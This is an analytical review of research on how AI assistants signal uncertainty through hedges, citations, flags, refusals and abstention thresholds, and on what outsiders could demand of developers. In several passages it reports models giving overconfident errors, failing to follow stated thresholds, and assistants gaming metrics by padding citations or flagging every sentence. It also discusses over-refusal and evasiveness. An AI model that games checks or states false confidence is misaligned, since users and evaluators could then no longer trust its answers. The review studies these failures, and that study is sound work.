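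The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong and probably worked by prompting people to check. People who saw first-person hedges clicked links and searched the internet somewhat more often, though these differences were not statistically significant. They still did no better than people without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet themselves. The assistant was right only half the time, so a more accurate one would probably have changed that comparison.

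People respond strongly to wording when they have little else to go on. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

A model's normal, fluent explanation conveys little of its uncertainty to users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than chance (0.5). The models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

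In another experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded, then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But their final answers didn't improve. The participants had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's reply, and most weren't experts. When they overruled the model, they were right on 33% of the questions, while the model had been right on 39%. Kim, Liao and colleagues let people search, which probably explains why doubt led to better answers in their experiment.

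### Do people open the links?

Users usually don't click the source links in AI answers. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including nearly 69,000 Google searches. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source link inside it about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. Many of those searches may have needed no checking, and people may behave differently when they ask a chatbot about their health.

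Even on medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues estimated that people clicked a link in only 2.7% of unhedged answers. Yet people said they had used the linked sources for about 75% of their answers. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the statistical model's averages are for a typical participant rather than the whole group, but there is clearly reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report their own checking.

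Links can raise trust without anyone opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate the replies. Some replies came with one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted replies with random citations more than replies with none, and trusted replies with relevant citations most. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

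People checked the citations on 9.8% of the replies that had them, and checking only meant hovering the mouse over a number to see the web address. They rated the replies they checked as less trustworthy. The experiment can't show whether they checked because they already doubted the replies or doubted them because of the addresses they saw.

Irrelevant citations also help a model win comparisons. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed people's choices between pairs of answers from models with web search. In its statistical model of these choices, citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, so users rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Since fewer than half of claims are supported by the citation right after them, many users are probably favoring answers because of citations that don't support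 the claims.

Users of a platform for questions about scientific literature were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) found that they preferred relevant citations attached to the statements they supported. A later analysis of the same platform, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that they slightly preferred answers with fewer citations from more varied sources. People who work with sources may notice bad ones more often, although users also ask different questions on the two platforms.

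Citations can still reduce overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant provided sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Citations may therefore make people more trusting when they only rate an answer, but help them catch errors when they have to answer a question themselves.

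### Does highlighting doubtful text help?

The evidence on highlighting is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested several ways to reduce overreliance, including a standing disclaimer and highlighting words with high model uncertainty. According to Warren and colleagues, highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Claim flags could easily have the same effect, because more than half of them can fall on true statements.

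*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three kinds of uncertainty marks (on single tokens, on relations between facts, and on the whole output) with no marks. People who saw marks on single tokens agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own answers. Their stated confidence in the AI's replies was about the same as in the other groups, so a survey of trust would not have shown the change in behavior.

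One possible reason is that readers take the unmarked text as verified. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns of this risk for its own method of marking uncertain passages but does not test it on readers. The unmarked text can still include errors that the model repeats consistently. If a detector marks the wrong blood test but misses the wrong dose of trientine, the doctor could trust the dose more than if nothing had been marked.

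Highlights seem to work better when they show people what to do. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished faster when the highlights marked code they would probably need to edit.

### How do people react to refusals?

People dislike refusals more than wrong answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 experiment in which 599 people each saw 18 questions with prepared AI responses. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four, with or without a reason such as conflicting information.

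On a five-point scale, people were about 0.75 points more satisfied with right answers than with wrong ones, and nearly two points more satisfied with either kind than with refusals. They also rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they preferred a doubtful answer to no answer.

When there were only two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

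Nahar and colleagues warn that if developers train models on people's ratings of single replies, the models may learn that a wrong answer gets a higher rating than "I don't know". This would add to the incentive to guess that accuracy tests already create.

Refusals didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. People were right about this in the experiment, because half of the answers were wrong in every group. The researchers spread the refusals evenly across the questions, whereas a well-trained model would refuse mainly where it was likely to be wrong. The result therefore doesn't show whether users would notice if a system became more reliable by abstaining.

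Abstention can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of financial decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random, and all the advice was sound. With the abstaining AI, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, while others tended to accept less.

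The researchers attribute the experts' reaction to lower mental effort, since weighing advice against one's own judgment is tiring. Experts accepted less advice as the session went on, but abstention slowed that decline. A doctor might therefore welcome an assistant that stays silent when unsure, while a patient might feel abandoned by it.

Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect in experiments, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned people money.

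### Would users switch to an assistant that always answers?

Users can easily switch assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey, found that many people use several and treat them as interchangeable. But the evidence on whether users would leave an assistant that refuses is indirect, because none of the experiments covered here let people choose between one that refuses and one that always answers.

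The best indication comes from the overall ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected at the end of each session, which included a rating of whether people intended to use the system in the future. On average, these ratings were no lower for systems that refused than for the one that always answered, but people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower.

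Most people seem to tolerate refusal rates of up to 22%, even though they dislike each refusal. But the sessions lasted about 17 minutes, and the participants were paid and had no personal need for the answers. Someone asking about a sick child may well try another assistant after three refusals in a row.

### Do users need training, or do small effects add up?

The conflicting interpretations of "85%", the low click rates and the credit people give to irrelevant citations suggest that some on-screen signals may do little unless someone teaches users what they mean. Plain language seems to need less explanation than a percentage or a colored mark. Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people only brief instructions and one practice task, yet first-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points. None of these experiments compared trained and untrained users, so they can't show how much training would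 add.

Another reading is that even small effects matter when a billion people use assistants. That depends on whether the signal appears mainly on wrong answers. Suppose assistants give a billion answers a day and 90% are right. A low-confidence label appears on 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and one in 20 readers who see the label discards the answer. Readers would discard 3.5 million wrong answers and 4.5 million right ones every day. If the same number of labels were placed at random, they would discard 0.8 million wrong answers and 7.2 million right ones.

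The first label is worth having if acting on a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as losing a right one, which is surely true of drug doses. If readers check the labeled answers instead of discarding them, they lose only time on the right ones. The figure of one reader in 20 is invented. Warren and colleagues measured a difference of 0.15 points in perceived accuracy after people saw a single screenshot. Nobody knows how many decisions that difference would change, or whether people would still notice the label after seeing it a hundred times.

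## Do the four measures deliver most of the benefit?

Calibrated confidence would let each user decide how likely an answer must be to be right before acting on it. Someone choosing a film might accept a 40% chance, while a doctor choosing a dose might want 95%. The four interim measures can provide most of this benefit when the assistant can find the answer in a published source, or when the developer's threshold happens to suit the user. They provide much less for one-off forecasts and original reasoning, and they often miss errors that the model makes consistently.

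### What a personal threshold is worth

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. Sixty of the answers are 95% likely to be right, 20 are 70% likely and 20 are 30% likely. Acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −k, and ignoring an answer is worth 0. On average, 77 of the answers are right and 23 are wrong.

With 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones, acting on all of them is worth 77 − 23 = 54 to a user with k = 1. If the assistant abstains below 50%, it withholds the 20 weakest answers, of which 6 are right and 14 wrong, and the total rises to 71 − 9 = 62. If this user saw the full scores, they would ignore the same 20 answers, so the scores would add nothing.

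A user with k = 9 should act only on answers that are more than 90% likely to be correct. Acting on all 80 answers left after abstention is worth 71 − 81 = −10, so this user does best to ignore them all, which is worth 0. With full scores, the user could act on only the 60 strongest answers, which is worth 57 − 27 = 30.

When k is 0.25, any answer with more than a 20% chance of being right is worth trying. A programmer who can test a suggested command in seconds is in this position. Acting on every answer is worth 71.25, and abstention lowers this to 68.75.

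| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | No signal | Assistant abstains below 50% | Assistant abstains below 90% | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71.25 | 68.75 | 56.25 | 71.25 |
| 1 | 54 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| 4 | 0 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A fixed threshold therefore helps the users whose stakes match it. The 90% threshold helps cautious users as much as full scores would, but a user with k = 1 gains nothing from it.

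Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, judge a signal for all users together by averaging over the users' thresholds for acting. They treat every threshold t from 0 to 1 as equally common and set the penalty for acting on a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). If users act whenever the stated confidence s is at least t, a right answer scores s on average and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.95 and a wrong one about −2.05. They prove that the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

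By this measure, full scores in the example are worth 55.8 per 100 answers, abstaining below 50% is worth 51.3, and no signal is worth 43.2, provided users know how often the answers they see are right. Abstention therefore delivers about 65% of the gain from full scores. With the 90% threshold, the share falls to 38%. The probabilities in the example are invented, and their AUROC of 0.85 is at the top of the published range for factual questions.

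The verbal confidence of real models is much less useful. Wu and colleagues scored 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, all 12 scored below zero, so users who followed the stated confidence would have done worse than users who ignored every answer. Correcting the confidence of five models against graded answers raised their scores only to about zero. The correction removed the overconfidence, but the models were seldom right, and their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well.

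On multiple-choice medical exam questions, all 12 models scored above zero, mainly because they were usually right. GPT-4o scored 0.70, and a user who knew only that it got 91.3% of these questions right would have scored the same. So the benefit that interim measures have to match is sometimes small, even when confidence is well calibrated.

### Can users tell the assistant their threshold?

If assistants adjusted their abstention to each user's stakes, a fixed threshold would no longer be a problem. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models do this, using 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Moon prompted them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold.

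The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% actually lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and 5.5 points without it. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. One model made such decisions on 40% of the questions.

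The models barely applied the rule even when they were told how likely an answer was to be correct. To check whether not knowing this had been the problem, Moon showed them a candidate answer, its probability of being correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037.

Larger models responded more to stated stakes in tests by Kalai and colleagues, but not in others. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini abstained about equally often regardless of the penalty.

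A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. When Wang and colleagues did this using the models' stated confidence, all ten models did better at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash improved from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten remained below zero, so declining every question would still have scored higher.

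Moon also tried applying a threshold outside the model, to the probability the model gave that its own answer was true, corrected against graded answers. When the graded answers came from the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%. When they came from a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 75%. An adjustable threshold therefore needs a domain-restricted score and has the same limits as that score.

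### Which measure suits which request?

The value of each measure also depends on what the user asks for.

| Kind of request | Most useful measure | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | Trained abstention, or citations if the assistant searches | Consistent errors, and users whose stakes don't match the threshold |
| Recent events | Retrieval with citations | Wrong early reports, especially when sites copy one another |
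| Long reports | Citations and claim flags | Omissions, and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence |
| Specialist advice | Citations to published guidance, plus a domain-restricted score | Whether the guidance fits the particular case |
| Forecasts | Domain-restricted score | One-off questions unlike the tested ones |
| Contested questions | Citations to the main positions | Disagreements about values, which no confidence score could settle either |
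| Original reasoning | Domain-restricted score, if the results can be graded | Most new problems |

Abstention now works well for stable facts in the best case. Only about 4–7% of the answers Google's newest models gave on AA-Omniscience were wrong. For recent events, a signal based on the model's memory can mislead. A model trained before an election may name the previous office-holder every time, so its answers look consistent, and only a search can reveal the change.

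A reader would learn little from a single confidence score for a long report, because most of its sentences may be right and one badly wrong. Citations and flags point to particular statements, although fewer than half of claims are supported by the citation right after them. Neither shows what the report leaves out. A report on trientine, for example, could cite every sentence correctly and still omit an interaction with another medicine.

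Results on exam questions can be too encouraging in specialist fields. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 23.4% for frontier models on medical reasoning tasks, where the models stated high confidence even when they were wrong. Exam questions come with a short list of options, one of which is right, but questions about a real patient don't. A citation can confirm a published dose, but it can't confirm that the dose suits a particular patient.

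Abstaining helps little with forecasts, because the probability is the answer. An assistant that declined to give any forecast below 90% would withhold a well-founded forecast of a 60% chance of rain. Sources can provide past frequencies and recent news, but only a record of earlier forecasts can show whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

On contested questions, an assistant needs to explain why it is uncertain. Yona and colleagues point out that a single number can't distinguish "It depends on what you meant" from "I do not recall". If people disagree about whether a policy is fair, there is no right answer to calibrate a score against. Calibrated confidence would therefore add little to the interim measures on these questions.

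The gap is largest for original reasoning, such as a new proof, a diagnosis from an unusual set of symptoms or a business plan. No page contains the conclusion, so a checker's failure to find support for it is almost no evidence that it is wrong. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, models' scores on competition mathematics ranged from −6.52 to 0.57, so verbal confidence on the same problems can be useful from one model and very harmful from another. A program can test some results, such as code, but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail.

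A right conclusion doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on comparisons between two candidates and asked separately about the supporting facts. One configuration of DeepSeek got both supporting answers right for only 62% of the comparisons it answered correctly. It may have reached the others through shortcuts that happened to work, so a score based on past successes could be unreliable on a slightly different problem.

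### Do the measures share the weakness of verbal confidence?

A critic could object that most of the interim measures require an ability that verbal confidence lacks, which is telling right answers from wrong ones. This applies to abstention, flags based on a model's internal signals, and domain-restricted scores. If the model has no signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, relabeling its confidence as a refusal or a flag adds nothing.

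Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a model's confidence affects how often it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they added a vector to the activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

A follow-up study suggests that this internal state is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer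 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

One reply is that a system can use a score without the model stating it. In the four non-reasoning models that Kumaran tested, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where verbal confidence was near chance. A developer can use such scores to withhold or flag answers even if the model describes its own uncertainty badly.

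This answers only part of the objection. For reasoning models, verbal confidence beat token probability in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons. The probe's score of 0.66 only matched that of verbal confidence and token probability combined, so reading the activations added no information about correctness. Better ways of reading internal signals can make interim measures more useful than verbal confidence, but there may be a similar limit to how well any of these signals can predict correctness.

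The better reply is that retrieval brings in evidence from outside the model. The prescribing information for trientine is equally reliable whether or not the model can judge its own memory. Kim and colleagues found that only methods using external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the errors that small models repeated however the question was worded. Even those methods corrected only about 20% of them, partly because the added information doesn't always contain the missing fact.

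Yona and colleagues argue that search doesn't remove the need for self-knowledge either, because the model has to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that contradicts its memory. A developer can avoid the first decision by making the model search every time, but this adds delay and unnecessary searches. The model still has to make the second decision, because if it always trusts the page, it will repeat the page's errors.

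### Faithful uncertainty as a rival to abstaining

Yona and colleagues prefer a different goal, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model is faithful if the confidence in its wording matches how consistently it would give the same answer. For example, it should clearly hedge a trientine dose that it gave in six of ten attempts, but state the dose plainly if it gave the same one all ten times.

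Hedging avoids much of the loss caused by abstaining, because it keeps the right answers that abstaining would remove along with the wrong ones. It presents all of these answers to the user as hypotheses. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a suspicion that needs a test.

Suppose the assistant in the invented example gives all 100 answers and hedges the 40 that are less than 90% likely to be right. Averaged over all thresholds, this delivers 87% of the gain from full scores, compared with 65% for abstaining when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Declining the weakest 20 answers and hedging the next 20 delivers 92%. So one reliable distinction between plain and hedged answers could provide most of the benefit of a numerical score, as long as users know roughly how often each kind is right.

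Faithfulness should also be easier to achieve than a perfect separation of truth from error. A developer can test it without an answer key by comparing a model's wording with its other answers to the same question. Current models' faithfulness is still poor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with a prompt designed to improve it, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

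Liu and colleagues then trained small models to do better:

1. The model gives a confidence score with each sentence of its answer.
2. The training program compares each score with the share of other sampled answers that don't contradict the sentence, and rewards a close match. It also rewards right answers and scores that fit the facts.
3. The model predicts how faithful its own scores are. Among the more faithful answers, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate.
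4. Another model rewrites the answer, turning the scores into hedges that suit the context.

Training on 2,000 questions raised the average faithfulness of the numerical scores over ten question sets from 0.60 to 0.84 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model of the same size. Neither model became less accurate, and the gains carried over to mathematics and other subjects outside the training set, which calibration training has often failed to achieve.

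However, a small model's faithful report of its consistency can still be less informative than a larger model's, because its consistency may be a weaker predictor of correctness. The Brier scores for predicting correctness from consistency (lower is better) were 0.26 for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen after training, compared with 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Words are also a coarse scale. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured how consistently 13 models used phrases such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions predicted its confidence on similar questions with an average error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different set. So "I think" could signal different levels of confidence in answers about history and medicine.

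Much of the apparent stability in how models rank their phrases came from sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Developers should therefore rely on the difference between hedged and unhedged answers, and not expect users to learn fine distinctions between "probably" and "likely".

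A model could also learn to hedge based on cues in the question, such as a rare name, rather than on its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend tests that change the model's internal state and check whether its wording changes too.

### What about confident errors?

The weakness of faithful uncertainty is that it doesn't flag errors the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong dose ten times out of ten, the faithful reply states that dose without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them. These errors are the most dangerous kind for the doctor, because nothing in the reply signals a need to check the dose.

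Errors that repeat across samples also appear to be common. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers for which every sample had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled confident errors from instruction-trained models, and the same invented name came back in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the models before that training and only 0.51 after it, although other studies have found it much more useful on instruction-trained models.

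Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but just as many consistent errors, or slightly more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also cites a test on difficult science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

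Some apparently confident errors occur because the prompt doesn't give the model the option of expressing doubt. When Kim and colleagues used only prompts that asked for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers persisted however the question was reworded. After they added a prompt that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the model expressed uncertainty at least once on another 32%. A model that expresses uncertainty under one prompt may still not do so under the prompt a user writes, but because the uncertainty is detectable in these cases, training could get the model to express it.

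Abstention handles confident errors no better than hedging does. A model that gives the wrong dose with full confidence won't hedge or abstain, and a score based on its consistency will be high. Token probabilities can catch some of these errors. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, they indicated more uncertainty for consistent errors than for consistent right answers on six of seven question sets, though the two groups overlapped a lot. To catch the rest, the assistant needs outside evidence.

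### How the measures combine and conflict

The measures work best in sequence. For the trientine question, the assistant would first search for the prescribing information, and a checker would compare the assistant's dose with the page. If the page supports the dose, the doctor gets a citation, and if the page contradicts it, the assistant should correct it. If no page gives a pediatric dose, the assistant can decline or give a hedged answer with a flag. It can also show a score in that case, but only if the developer has tested scores on children's doses under the same conditions.

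Some combinations of measures interfere with each other. For example, when a model trained to abstain declines a question, there is no answer for a checker to verify or a score to describe. A filter applied to finished answers avoids this problem because the model has already produced an answer.

Retrieval can also hide uncertainty. If the assistant reads the same page before each of ten attempts, it will probably give the same dose each time, even if the page is about adults. That consistency comes from the page rather than the assistant's own knowledge, so a rule that uses consistency to decide when to hedge or abstain will treat the answer as safe. Joren and colleagues similarly found that models abstained less often after reading text that didn't contain the answer.

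A developer who changes another measure also has to retest a domain-restricted score. If the model is made to abstain more, for instance, it will answer a different and probably easier set of questions.

Signals can also contradict each other, for example when a confident sentence carries a flag. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by merging token probabilities, repeated samples, retrieved evidence and checkers' verdicts into one calibrated score. The system then refuses to answer when the risk is above a level the user has chosen, which also solves the problem of the fixed threshold. But the system has to learn the score from graded answers, so the score is reliable only on questions similar to the graded ones. Users also can't tell from a single number whether a source contradicted the dose or the search found nothing. A developer could have the assistant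 use the merged score to decide whether to answer and still tell the doctor, "I found only the adult dose."

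## What should outside pressure ask developers for?

Outsiders should ask developers for a record that testers can check, showing how often the assistant in everyday use answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer, and how confident it was each time. Fixed targets, such as a minimum share of citations that support the claims they accompany, are easier to explain but also easier to game. Developers can have assistants decline to answer, cite sources and flag uncertain answers now, while also giving testers a confidence score for every answer, which would let them see whether calibration is improving.

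Users put little pressure on developers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and that people tend to rate refusals below wrong answers. Developers already have strong incentives to expand models' knowledge, as Yona and colleagues point out, so outside pressure probably achieves more when it concerns how models handle gaps in their knowledge. Campaigners can publicize bad results, buyers can write tests into contracts, evaluators can change what they score, and regulators can require disclosure.

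### Six demands compared

| Demand | Can outsiders measure it? | Easiest way to game it | Main cost to the developer | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of errors against questions answered | Only in part, unless the developer supplies scores | Choosing easy questions | Unflattering comparisons with rivals | Improves ranking of answers, not the stated numbers |
| Minimum rate of citation support | Yes, though graders often disagree | Adding easy claims with good links | Better search and slower answers | Almost none |
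| Claim flags | Yes, by grading the same statements | Flagging nearly everything | Extra searches, delay and clutter | Little |
| Tested scores in named domains | Yes, with new questions | Picking an easy domain | Expert grading at each release | Advances it one domain at a time |
| Calibrated verbal confidence by default | Yes | Always stating the average accuracy | Retraining, and perhaps less satisfied users | This is the full goal |
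| Benchmarks that penalize wrong guesses | Yes | Being cautious only when a prompt mentions penalties | Small | Advances it if the tests use several penalties |

A curve of right answers against error rate is much harder to game than a single limit on errors. Suppose a regulator allows at most 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Last year's model gave 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and this year's gives 40 right and 5 wrong. If last year's model would have produced the same 40 and 5 with a stricter threshold for answering, the developer has only made it more cautious. Yona and colleagues therefore ask developers to show more right answers at the same error rate. They also want tests for side effects, because a model that learns to decline obscure questions can become evasive about well-known facts or less useful for coding.

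However, the curve depends only on how the assistant ranks its answers, so it would look the same if every confidence score were far too high. A campaigner who wants calibration has to ask for the scores as well.

An assistant can easily meet a minimum rate of citation support by padding its answers. Suppose an answer about trientine makes ten claims and its citations support five of them, but not the dose. If the assistant adds ten background statements about Wilson disease, each with a good link, the rate rises from 50% to 75%, but the dose is still unsupported. Testers can prevent this by deciding in advance which claims matter, such as the dose, and checking only those. They also need to use the same graders every time, since graders often disagree, as they did in Amani and colleagues' audit.

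A rule that only requires flags does little, because an assistant can catch every error by flagging every sentence. Testers need to know what share of false statements the assistant flags and what share of true ones. They can measure both by grading answers without seeing the flags, then comparing their grades with the flags. With current checkers, a requirement to catch 95% of errors would probably fill most answers with false alarms.

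Buyers are in a better position than regulators to ask for domain-restricted scores. A hospital can name the domain it cares about, such as children's doses, and withhold its own graded questions from the developer. An assistant can achieve a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy, so the hospital could also require a lower Brier score than the assistant would get that way.

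The same requirement would work for verbal confidence in the default assistant. But no training method has yet made verbal confidence reliable across subjects, so a regulator who set a short deadline would probably get vague hedging or the same score for every answer. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining and become more overconfident when developers train them to be helpful. A regulator could ask developers to report calibration before and after the helpfulness training, although outsiders without access to the earlier model couldn't verify the figures.

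### Rescoring the benchmarks developers already use

Kalai and colleagues want to penalize wrong guesses in the main tests on which developers compete. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but the team wrote in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of the work that a good one "has little effect against hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals". One of the tests they would change is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can repair real software. A model would lose points for a failed repair but not for declining to submit one.

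Each question would state its penalty for a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can carry. Developers would therefore be unlikely to agree on one hidden penalty for everything. Even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the test states it, because every model receives the same rules. A penalty of zero gives the ordinary accuracy score, so benchmark results could stay comparable with those from earlier years.

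Asking the same questions at several penalties also tests calibration without asking for a confidence score. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model three times and tells it to answer only above a stated chance of being right:

| Stated threshold | Questions answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 62 |
| 75% | 60 | 54 |
| 90% | 40 | 38 |

If the model drops questions as the threshold rises and doesn't change its other answers, it answered 20 questions at the 50% threshold that it declined at 75%. A calibrated model would get 50–75% of these right, but this one got only 8 (62 − 54), or 40%. Of the 20 it answered at 75% but declined at 90%, it got 16 right, or 80%, which is within the expected range of 75–90%. So the model is overconfident about the answers it was least sure of, even though 78% of all its answers at the 50% threshold were right. Kalai and colleagues call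 the ability to pass such a test behavioral calibration.

Current models often fail tests with open rubrics. Moon found that small models barely respond to a stated threshold, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero at high penalties. An open rubric gives developers a reason to fix this failure, which ordinary accuracy tests don't detect.

The main weakness of open rubrics is that a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions points, and someone asking about a sick child doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers. Testers should therefore also ask the questions in ordinary wording, and developers should publish the threshold their assistant is meant to use by default.

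Kalai et al. and Yona et al. disagree about how much incentives can achieve. Kalai et al. describe hallucination as a result of training and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Yona et al. think models may lack the information to distinguish all their errors from what they know, in which case harsher scoring would mostly produce more refusals. They would prefer to reward honest hedging.

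An evaluator can act on both views by penalizing hedged errors less than confident ones and giving hedged right answers less credit than confident ones. Without the second rule, a model would score best by hedging everything. The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training follows both rules, and evaluators could use it for scoring.

### Do rankings change what developers build?

Artificial Analysis counts guessing against models in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on it in September 2026, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis attributed the gain to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. Argon's score on Terminal Bench 4, one of the agent tests, rose by 53 points, so caution explains only some of the improvement.

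OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, although both had much higher hallucination rates than Argon. A model that guesses often can therefore reach the top of this ranking if it knows more or performs better elsewhere.

OpenAI's record shows how weak the incentive still is. The company's published rules for its models rank a wrong answer as worse than no answer, and most of the team that called for rescoring worked there. Its smaller models became more cautious for a time, but GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra.

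Google's change may not have been a response to the ranking either, but to customers' complaints, legal risk or a decision by its researchers. Artificial Analysis could strengthen the incentive by publishing the ranking at several different penalties for wrong answers. A law firm could then choose a model from a table with a high penalty, while a screenwriter could use one with a lower penalty.

Outside measurement doesn't always lead to improvement. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, kept its chatbot audit results anonymous for a year to encourage developers to cooperate. In its 2025 audit, chatbots that had earlier declined some prompts about false news claims answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were wrong. NewsGuard then began naming the chatbots.

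### What independent audits can show

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, wants auditors who don't work for AI companies. It reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems. In October 2026, Full Fact published the first results of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

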